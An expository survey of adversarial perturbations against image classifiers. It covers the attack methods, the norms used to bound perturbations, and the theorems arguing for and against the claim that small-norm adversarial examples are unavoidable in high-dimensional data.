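# Transferable adversarial perturbations and whether small-norm attacks are inevitable in deep networks

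## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what "inevitable" could mean

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "ox" or "traffic light". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. The changed input is called an adversarial example. People often cannot see any difference between the original and changed images, and a perturbation computed on one network frequently works on a second network as well.

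Researchers have known of this weakness in deep networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences, most of which failed. It is harder to say whether the weakness is inevitable, partly because "inevitable" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

### The discovery

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013). They ran a numerical optimiser on the pixels of ordinary images to find nearby images that the network would mislabel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises their results and describes the search as reliable. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the human eye could not tell some of the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled classifiers with a different architecture or different training images,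 and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the perturbations were not a random artefact of one training run.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues had made the same discovery slightly earlier, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted in 2017). Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, treats the two discoveries as concurrent, noting that Biggio's paper was published earlier in 2013 and Szegedy's went online late that year. Biggio's group altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier read it as a "7", capping the total change at the equivalent of about 6 of 255 grey levels per pixel. Their more practical target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any, so the experiment allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past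 a linear detector.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the problem back to 2004 work on spam filters, in which a few well-chosen changes to an email defeated a linear filter and left the message readable. So the depth of deep networks cannot fully explain the problem.

### Norms and budgets

The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length √(Σδᵢ²), and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that change (not strictly a norm, though it is usually called one). The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ that the attacker may use, in whichever norm the experimenter has picked.

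In CIFAR-10, a widely used test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That gives n = 3,072 values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The standard perturbation budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, which is eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and 0.5 in ℓ2. The possible images fill a 3,072-dimensional cube whose longest diagonal is √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so the ℓ2 budget is less than 1% of the greatest distance between two images.

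Neither budget contains the other. Shifting every value by the full 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Using the whole ℓ2 budget on one colour value shifts that value by half its range, far more than the ℓ∞ budget allows. A network can therefore resist one kind of attack and fail under the other.

A perturbation budget chosen for one image size does not carry over to another, and larger images usually get larger budgets. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses an ℓ2 budget of 10 for its examples on larger photographs. The paper also shows that a perturbation's norm only loosely tracks how visible it is to people. An ℓ∞ perturbation, which limits the change to each pixel, made the classifier label an ox a "traffic light" but left visible marks in the smooth sky. A perturbation that changed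 only a small subset of pixels, with no limit on the change to each one, blended into the grass.

### How attacks find perturbations, and how to measure robustness

Training a network uses a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, and its gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves the image a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step takes the image outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Repeating this process is called projected gradient descent, the standard attack in the field. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes a single step, changing each pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

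Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. No one can try every perturbation, so researchers estimate it with attacks. A successful attack shows that an input can be misclassified within the budget, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it often overestimates it.

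In the early PDF experiments, neural networks looked much more robust than the linear detector. Biggio and colleagues found that this was because the networks' output function was flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so for most malicious files the search stopped almost at once. When they added a term that pulled the file towards regions full of legitimate files, the attack evaded many of the networks. The same thing has since happened to defences on a larger scale. Shafahi and colleagues list seven from a single 2018 conference that Athalye and co-workers broke. Testers now usually give the attacker full knowledge of the network (a white-box attack), which Biggio and Roli regard as the worst-case setting, but the search can still get stuck where the gradient is close to zero.

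A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy. The simplest kind uses a limit on how fast the network's outputs can vary. If the gap between the top score and the runner-up is m, and that gap can change by at most L per unit of distance, then no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the label. If an attack breaks 40 of 100 images and a certificate covers 45, robust accuracy on those images is between 45% and 60%, and only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range. The proofs tend to be loose for large networks.

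The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the trainer attacks the current network on a batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to label the attacked images correctly. In symbols, the aim is to choose weights θ that minimise the average over training pairs (x, y) of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y).

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes adversarial training as a two-player zero-sum game in which the trainer minimises what the attacker maximises. The idea goes back to Szegedy's paper, when the attacker's search took too much computation to be practical. Trainers then tried a faster one-step attack, but the resulting networks resisted only that attack and were still fooled by attacks with several steps. Versions that run a multi-step search at every update have withstood later attacks much better, though their robust accuracy on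 photographs remains below ordinary accuracy.

A perturbation transfers if it is computed on one model, the source, and succeeds against another, the target. An attacker who cannot inspect the target can therefore train a surrogate on similar data, attack the surrogate, and submit the result to the target.

### Three definitions that usually agree

Papers differ on what "gives a wrong label" means. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by what each paper compares the new prediction with. Let h(x) be the classifier's label for the original input x, let c(x) be the true label, and let x′ be a point within the budget of x.

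| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | Can a perfect classifier have any? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Yes |

If the classifier labels the original correctly and the perturbation does not change the true label, then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label and the definitions coincide. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate classifier of photographs and a budget too small to change what a person sees. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

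In theory, the prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules on strings of random bits that output "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule has 10 bits on its list and the learned rule has those 10 plus 90 unnecessary ones. A random string has about 50 zeros among the learned rule's 100 bits, so an attacker must flip about 50 bits to change its prediction from "no" to "yes". But the attacker can cause an error by flipping only the zeros among the 10 bits that matter, about five on average, which makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". The learned rule is therefore about ten times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition.

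The choice of definition determines which classifiers an inevitability theorem covers. An error-region theorem applies only to classifiers that already make some mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance condition. They draw a point from a class and ask whether the classifier assigns any nearby point to a different class. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues categorize this as prediction change, but the Shafahi paper compares the prediction with the original point's class.) Shafahi and colleagues' results therefore apply even to a perfect classifier, but where two classes lie very close together, some of the "adversarial examples" may belong to the other class.

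### What "inevitable" could mean

Some vulnerable inputs are trivially unavoidable. Any classifier that uses at least two labels has a boundary between them, and a tiny perturbation can move an input right beside the boundary across it. A large enough perturbation can also turn a picture of an ox into a picture of a traffic light, in which case the classifier should change its label. The inevitability claims worth debating concern a sizeable share of the inputs a classifier will meet, and perturbations small enough to preserve the true label.

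The definitions above require only that a bad point exist within the budget, but Diochnos and colleagues note that finding it may be computationally infeasible. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) treats perturbations that nobody can compute as no problem in practice, so it defines failure in terms of what an efficient attacker can find. This distinction has mattered little so far for image networks, since gradient attacks find the perturbations quickly.

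With that settled, "inherent" or "inevitable" still covers three separate claims.

The boldest claim is that every possible classifier for a given data distribution is vulnerable, including classifiers that nobody could write down. Evidence for it has to come from the distribution itself, through theorems about how classes fill a high-dimensional space or measurements of how close real classes are to one another. Diochnos and colleagues prove such a result for uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits. Whatever the task, if a classifier errs on 1% of strings, an attacker who may change about 117 bits can raise the error to 50%. They acknowledge that photographs are nothing like random bits, so the theorem leaves open what happens on CIFAR-10. No number of broken defences can establish the claim, because each concerns one classifier. A single robust classifier would refute it for the data and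 perturbation budget in question. Human vision is the obvious candidate, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, count people's apparent robustness as evidence against the claim.

A much weaker claim is that every network trained in the usual way, to minimise average error on unperturbed images, is vulnerable. Attacks on trained networks test this claim directly, and some theory supports it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that adversarial examples exist for trained two-layer networks. The claim can hold even when the claim about the data is false. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres and found adversarial examples near most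 points. Yet Bubeck and colleagues observe that a rule based on each point's distance from the centre solves the task robustly.

The remaining claim is that robust classifiers may exist, but no one could learn one with a feasible amount of data and computation. It implies the claim about usual training, since usual training is one feasible method, and the claim about the data implies both of the others. The reverse implications do not hold. Bubeck and colleagues separate needing too much data from needing too much computation. They add another possibility, that a workable algorithm exists but researchers have not found it yet, in which case adversarial vulnerability is not inevitable.

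Learning theory offers evidence on how much data and computation robust learning requires. Schmidt and colleagues exhibited particular distributions on which robust learning takes many more examples than ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that in the worst case over all distributions, the number of examples that suffices for ordinary learning also suffices for robust learning, up to a constant factor, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. Both results can hold because a distribution can be unusually easy for ordinary learning but not for robust learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee is that the learned classifier will be about as robust as the best one in a reference family, so if no classifier in that family is robust, the learned one may not be either. Their result also doesn't limit computing time,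 and the basic form of their procedure trains a separate classifier on every possible subset of the training data. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier, but which a broad class of learning algorithms cannot solve robustly without an exponential number of queries to the data.

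## The view that the data distribution limits every classifier

The strongest inevitability claim is that every possible classifier is vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues proved this without assuming anything about how the classifier works or was trained. Their one substantial assumption is that no class concentrates too much of its probability in a small part of the space of possible images. Under that assumption, nearly every image in a class is a short distance from an image that the classifier labels differently.

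The proof relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. If a set fills at least half of such a space, nearly all the points outside the set lie very close to it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the usual formal version, the concentration function. For each distance ε, it is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set filling at least half. On a high-dimensional sphere, this share falls exponentially as ε grows. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, explains that letting an attacker perturb every point in a region amounts to expanding the region. Where regions expand quickly, small perturbations therefore reach almost every point in the space.

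### The argument on a sphere

Shafahi and colleagues begin with data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where the geometry is simplest. The classifier divides the surface among its labels. Their proof applies to any label c whose region covers at most half of the surface. This condition excludes at most one label, because two regions can't both cover more than half.

1. Everything outside c's region covers at least half of the sphere.
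2. Take the ε-expansion of that outside set, which adds every point within distance ε of it. A classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, guarantees that this expansion is at least as large as the expansion of an exact half-sphere, whatever the shape of the boundary. The expanded half-sphere misses at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
3. A point of class c is safe only if the classifier labels it c and gives the same label to every point within ε. Safe points therefore lie outside the expanded set, and they fill at most the small share that it misses.
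4. Let V_c be the highest density of class c, relative to an even spread over the sphere. A patch covering a share s of the surface can hold at most V_c·s of the class's probability.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives Theorem 1. With probability at least

1 − V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2),

a random point from class c either already has the wrong label or has an adversarial example within ε. The proof measures distance along the surface, which is never shorter than the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, so the guarantee holds for those norms as well.

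The number of dimensions, n, appears in the exponent, so it has a large effect. On a globe, where n is 3, widening a hemisphere by 0.05 raises its share of the surface from 50% to about 52.5%. With n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same widening raises the share to more than 98%. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever equator is chosen.

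### From the sphere to the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, where the proof for the sphere does not apply. On the cube, the shape with the smallest expansion depends on both its volume and ε, so no single shape can replace the half-sphere in the proof. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem by using Gaussian vectors, whose coordinates are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

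Among all sets with the same probability under a standard Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded by a given distance. If a half-space has probability Φ(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, expanding it by a distance t raises its probability to Φ(a + t), in any number of dimensions.

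The Gaussian result carries over to the cube because applying Φ to every coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this mapping shrinks every distance to at most that fraction of its original length. Expanding a set by √(2π)·ε, about 2.5ε, in Gaussian space therefore expands its image in the cube by at most ε. So if a set fills at least half of the cube, expanding it by ε makes it fill at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube.

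The remaining steps match those on the sphere, with the density bound U_c in place of V_c. Replacing Φ by a standard approximation for the tail of the bell curve gives Theorem 2. For ℓ2 perturbations, the share of class c that the classifier mislabels or that has an adversarial example within ε is at least

1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which makes it stronger than what the proof establishes. The Gaussian step in the appendix gives π. The error seems to come from the tail approximation quoted there, which lacks a factor of one half in its exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out the error and use π. Shafahi and colleagues also wrote π on their own summary page from September 2018, but they left ε out of the denominator.

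The formula does not contain n, but the dimension still matters because the cube's diagonal, √n, grows with it. A perturbation of length 1 is 1.8% of the diagonal for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. If the density bound stayed the same as images grew, the perturbation needed would become a smaller and smaller fraction of the diagonal.

### What the bound guarantees in a simple case

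If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, the density bound is 2. At ε = 1 the formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.0069, so at least 98.6% of each class is vulnerable. This holds in any number of dimensions and for any classifier that assigns half of the cube to each label.

Using Φ instead of the approximation gives slightly tighter figures. The table shows the guaranteed share of vulnerable or mislabelled points when the classifier assigns half of the cube to the class. "Nothing" means the bound is below zero.

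| Perturbation budget | U_c = 2 | U_c = 20 | U_c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 79% | nothing | nothing |
| ℓ2, ε = 1 | 98.8% | 88% | nothing |
| ℓ2, ε = 2 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 6% | nothing | nothing |

In 3,072 dimensions, even a slight restriction on the values can give a class a density of 200. If a class filled a cube with each value confined to 99.8% of its range, its density would be about 470, enough to cancel the guarantee at ε = 1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, which is a far stronger restriction than trimming 0.2% off each range.

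The example also shows that the corrupted-instance definition can be awkward. The two classes share a boundary, so every "adversarial example" for a perfect classifier really belongs to the other class.

The problem also arises for classes that don't touch. A class with a density bound of 20 must occupy at least a twentieth of the cube. By the same expansion argument, the points within 1.7 of that class fill at least 99.5% of the cube. The remaining 0.5% can hold at most 10% of another class with the same density bound, so at least 90% of the other class lies within 1.7 of the first. The density assumption therefore forces the true classes to lie very close together, which is hard to believe of classes as different as oxen and traffic lights.

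### Why the ℓ∞ guarantee is weak

At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the tighter form guarantees only about 6% even in the favourable case of two half-cubes, and the simplified formula guarantees nothing. The guarantees are this weak partly because the proof derives the ℓ∞ result from the ℓ2 result with the same ε, using the fact that a perturbation with ℓ2 length at most ε cannot change any single value by more than ε. This accounts only for perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.031, whereas an attacker with this ℓ∞ budget can reach a length of 1.74.

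A better proof would not raise the guaranteed share much, though. A label could depend on only one of an image's 3,072 colour values, with images where that value is below one half in one class and all others in the second. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could then change the label only if that value were within 8/255 of one half. Such images make up 6.3% of each class, almost exactly the guaranteed share. Shafahi and colleagues likewise report that some sets nearly match their bound, and they conclude that proving vulnerability in ℓ∞ is inherently harder on the cube. Their ℓ∞ guarantee is much stronger on the sphere.

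The ℓ∞ guarantee is stronger when a classifier has many labels, because some of their regions must be small. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least one label covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a class were spread uniformly over a region that size, the tighter form of the bound would guarantee that nearly a quarter of the class is vulnerable to perturbations of 8/255. Real ImageNet classes are far from uniform over such regions, so this figure only illustrates how the bound behaves.

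### Few changed values, and existence alone

Theorem 3 covers attackers who may change only a few values but may change each one as much as they like within the permitted range. Here ε counts the changed values, and the share of class c that is mislabelled or vulnerable is at least

1 − 2·U_c·exp(−ε²/n).

The Gaussian argument doesn't work for this kind of attack, so Shafahi and colleagues adapt a method of the mathematician Michel Talagrand, which slices the cube along one coordinate and builds up the bound one dimension at a time. In the example with two half-cubes and 3,072 values, changing 136 of them (4.4%) is enough to reach 99% of a class. The number needed grows only with the square root of n, so for a 224 × 224 colour photograph it is about 950 of 150,528 values, or 0.6%.

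Theorem 4 needs no density bound, but it guarantees only that a class contains at least one vulnerable point. This time the proof expands the support of the class, meaning the set of points where the class can occur. Suppose the classifier assigns label c to less than half of the cube. If the ε-expansion of the support of class c fills more than half, it must include points that the classifier labels differently. For ℓ2 perturbations, the expansion is that large whenever the support has a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²).

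At ε = 10, the budget that Shafahi and colleagues use for their larger photographs, the required volume is about 10⁻¹³⁷. In 150,528 dimensions, a cube with sides of about 0.998 has roughly this volume, so a class that meets the requirement must still range over nearly the whole space. If ε equals the full diagonal √n, a class need only contain a cube with sides of 0.043, but Shafahi and colleagues warn that a guarantee at that distance has nothing to do with small perturbations.

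### Ways out, and the authors' verdict

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several reasons their guarantees might not apply to a real problem. The most important is a very high density. Photographs may lie on or near a thin surface inside the cube, in which case U_c is enormous or even infinite, and the bounds are vacuous. They reply that one can thicken the surface by adding a little random noise to every pixel, then apply the theorem to the thickened class and count the noise as part of the perturbation. This works in principle, but noise of up to 8/255 in either direction spreads each value over only a sixteenth of its range. Roughly speaking, each dimension that the surface lacks then multiplies the density by 16, so the thickened class remains far too dense unless the surface extends in nearly every direction.

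A classifier could also answer "don't know". If most of the cube had that label, the regions for real classes could be tiny and far apart, and an attacker might be unable to make the classifier label an ox as a traffic light. The attacker could still change the answer from "ox" to "don't know", which is also a failure, though often a less harmful one.

Reducing the number of dimensions before classification might help, provided it does not reduce accuracy or raise the density much. Compression, coarser pixel values and autoencoders (networks that squeeze an image into a short code and rebuild it) all reduce the number of dimensions, but the same paper lists image compression and autoencoders among the defences that attackers have broken. The remaining possibility is that adversarial examples exist but take too much computation to find.

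Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed. They argue that every classification problem has some limit that no classifier can beat, but that the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. Nobody can calculate the limit for a given dataset from these theorems, because it depends on U_c, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. Experiments on enlarged digits and CIFAR-10 led Shafahi and colleagues to suspect that the limits for complex images "may be far worse than our intuition tells us", which is much more cautious than saying that adversarial examples are inevitable.

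### Theorems that need the classifier to make mistakes

Other impossibility results use the same geometry with different assumptions. Several assume that a classifier makes some errors on ordinary inputs, and show that almost every other input must then lie close to one of those errors.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved such a result for their two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. In high dimensions, even a cap that covers a small share of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions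 and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this bound is about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.4 apart.

They trained 60 networks, using three designs and five training-set sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors lay about as far from typical points as the theorem permits, so the networks could become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet an attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

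The theorem does not cover a perfect classifier, which has no errors for a point to be near, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the result as covering even an optimal classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained a perfect classifier themselves, using hidden units that squared their inputs, which suits a task that depends on distance from the centre. With an unlimited supply of training points, it learned a boundary with no adversarial examples, but the same design still had them when trained on a million points.

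*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to build a robust classifier for the spheres. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about √2 apart, and points on the outer sphere are farther apart than that. Linking all pairs of points separated by at most slightly more than √2 joins the inner points into a single tightly connected group and leaves the outer points isolated. Features computed from this network separate the spheres robustly.

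The sphere theorem also does not carry over easily to real images. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, by constructing a hypothetical set of errors at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits, and its average distance from a digit was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. An error rate of about 1% on MNIST therefore does not by itself force errors to be as close to the digits as the network's were, and the network's fragility needs some further explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also describes the sphere bound as probably insufficient on its own to explain practical adversarial examples.

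Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018) generalised the argument beyond spheres. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, their theorem covers any data distribution with strong enough concentration of measure, including the uniform distribution over the cube. It uses the error-region definition, so unlike Shafahi's count, it doesn't treat an attack as successful when the altered input really belongs to its new class. The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes, which in practice includes every image classifier. It is doubtful whether the distribution of photographs is concentrated in the required way.

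Dohmatob's 2019 "no free lunch" theorem also supports this view. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, places it among the results that derive vulnerability from ordinary test error. These results assume that each class has a concentrated distribution, and conclude that any classifier with less than perfect accuracy has a misclassified point near every test example. He puts Shafahi's theorems in the same group, which does not seem right, since the proof of Theorem 2 never uses an error rate.

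### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

The density bound makes Theorem 2 useless for images on a thin surface. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids this problem by assuming instead that a generator turns a random Gaussian vector of d numbers, called a code, into an image, as some image-generating networks do. The images may then fill no volume in the cube. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the code makes only a small change in the image.

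Any classifier of images also divides up the space of codes, and the Gaussian inequality applies there directly. Let L be the most by which the generator can stretch a distance between two codes. If no label covers more than half of the images, at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2)

of the images have a differently labelled image within distance η. At η = 2L that is about 83%. After scaling, a typical image has a length of about √d. If the generator does not stretch distances (L = 1), a perturbation of length 2 is about 20% of a typical image when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000. The number of pixels does not appear in the bound at all, so the relevant dimension is that of the code.

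This theorem considers only perturbed images that the generator could have produced, a restriction that real attacks do not have. Fawzi and colleagues show that removing it need not make attacks much more effective. Any classifier can be modified to replace each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce and then classify that image. To change the modified classifier's output, an arbitrary perturbation must be at least half as large as the smallest one that changes the original classifier's output while staying within the generator's images.

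They also prove that two classifiers share adversarial perturbations if they disagree on at most a fraction δ of images and no label is too common. The guarantee above, lowered by 2δ, then holds for a single perturbation that changes both labels. For two classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, at least 73% of images have a shared perturbation of length 2L or less. The theorem shows that such a perturbation exists, but not that an attack on one classifier would find it, which transfer requires in practice.

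To compare the bound with real networks, Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 that takes 100 numbers as input. Their bound implies that, for at least a quarter of the generated images, an adversarial perturbation with a norm no larger than 10% of a typical image's norm can fool any classifier. The corresponding figure was 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and about 0.02% for ordinary networks, so the networks were at least 50 times more fragile than the bound implies. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose because they estimated the generator's smoothness conservatively. As it stands, though, the bound leaves nearly all of the networks' observed weakness unexplained.

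Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make no assumption about the data. They consider every possible image of n × n pixels that can be stored with a fixed number of bits, and treat all of these images alike. Their proof links any two images that differ in a single colour value, and shows that in any set containing at most half of the images, most are within a few links of an image outside the set. Small changes can therefore alter the label of most images in any class that covers at most half of all images, which includes every class except possibly one. For images of CIFAR-10's size, changing about 92 of the 3,072 values is enough to change the label of at least 99% of the images in a class of this size.

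They also show that no universal bound could be much stronger. A classifier that adds all the colour values and checks whether the total exceeds half the maximum is as robust as their theorem permits, up to a constant factor. Their bound is trivial in ℓ∞ because it allows each value to move across its whole range.

The title overstates the theorem. A "class" here means every image to which the classifier gives a certain label. Nearly all of those images look like static, and only a vanishingly small fraction are photographs. A classifier could be fragile on 99% of the images it labels "ox" and still be robust on every photograph of an ox. Shafahi's density bound addresses this gap between typical images that receive a label and typical images of the real class. Without an assumption of this kind, a theorem about all possible images implies nothing about the ones people care about.

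Dohmatob instead uses only the distance between the true classes, extending a 2019 result by Bhagoji and colleagues. The argument starts with two equally common classes and pairs off examples from opposite classes that lie within the attack budget of each other. Under attack, no classifier can be right about both members of a pair, because even if it labels both correctly, the attacker can turn one into the other. If such pairs cover 40% of each class, robust accuracy cannot exceed 80%. The argument doesn't rely on high-dimensional geometry or on errors on unperturbed examples, but it gives no limit where the classes are far apart.

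A theorem about every classifier must also apply to people, and researchers draw different conclusions from this. Fawzi and colleagues treat human robustness as possible evidence against their theorem's assumptions. If small perturbations do not fool people, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very long codes. Dai and Gifford accept that people are vulnerable too and look for the perturbations that affect them. They imagine a person who labels images on a screen but gives no label to static. Their theorem then implies that most of the labelled images can each lose their label through a small change. As an example of a small change with a large effect, they give a line drawing of a parachute, which alters few pixels but is recognizable even over random static. Such a drawing can be large in ℓ2, though, and it is clearly visible.

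## The view that natural image classes leave room for a robust classifier

The theorems that guarantee adversarial examples apply only to classes that spread widely over the space of possible images. One objection is that photographs fill too little of that space to meet this condition.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned this objection into two theorems. One gives a necessary condition on the data for a robust classifier to exist, and the other gives a sufficient condition. They started from the apparent robustness of human vision.

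### A robust class must fit into a small volume

Pal and colleagues scale the data so that every possible input lies in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. They also assume that real inputs stay at least ε away from the ball's surface, so that no perturbation leaves the ball. A class is localized if some region S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and has a volume of at most C·exp(−nε), where C is a constant. (Pal and colleagues originally wrote "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized", as does *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), which applies the idea to the internal representations of pretrained networks.)

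By Theorem 2.1, if a classifier has robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then at least one class must be localized, with C equal to the volume of the region the classifier labels as that class.

1. Robust accuracy is an average over the classes, so for at least one class k it is 1 − δ or higher.
2. Let A be the region that the classifier labels k. The safe points of class k lie at least ε inside A. Call this shrunken region A⁻. It holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
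3. Expanding A⁻ by ε gives a region that still fits inside A. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality, a classical result on the volume of combined shapes, then gives Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the whole ball.
4. A fits inside B, so the last term is at least ε·Vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε)·Vol(A).

With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Most of this apparently severe restriction on the data comes from the assumption that real inputs stay ε away from the ball's surface, which already places them in a smaller ball with (1 − ε)ⁿ of the total volume. Pal and colleagues' example of a trivial classifier shows this. If 95% of the images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust accuracy of 95%. Its region A is the entire ball, so the theorem adds nothing to the assumption.

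Localization is also not sufficient for a robust classifier. Pal and colleagues point out that every class could be localized in the same small region, in which case even an accurate classifier might not exist.

Localization does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, even when the classes don't overlap. For example, a ball of radius 0.9 inside the unit ball can be cut in half through its centre, with each of two classes spread evenly over one half. Both classes are localized for ε = 0.1. In 3,072 dimensions, 99.8% of the points lie within 0.05 of the cut, so reflecting one of them across the cut moves it less than 0.1 and puts it in the other class. By the pairing argument that Dohmatob uses, no classifier can have a robust accuracy much above 50%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that localization invalidates the assumptions behind the inevitability theorems. This is true of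 theorems that require a class to spread over the whole space, but points can also concentrate near a class boundary within a smaller region.

### Keeping the classes apart

Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. Each class k must have a region S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability. When the regions of all the other classes are expanded by 2ε, together they must contain at most γ of class k's probability. If this holds for every class, the data are strongly localized, and Theorem 3.1 guarantees a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ − γ.

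The classifier assigns label k to every point that is within ε of S_k and more than ε from all the other regions. The remaining points can have any label. If an input is in S_k and more than 2ε from the other regions, a perturbation of length ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label stays correct. At most δ + γ of each class lies outside S_k or within 2ε of another region.

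This proof does not use the volume of the regions. An expansion of only ε is not enough in general, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might need no more than that. If two classes each consist of a single point and the points are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move either point to the midpoint, and any label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of them.

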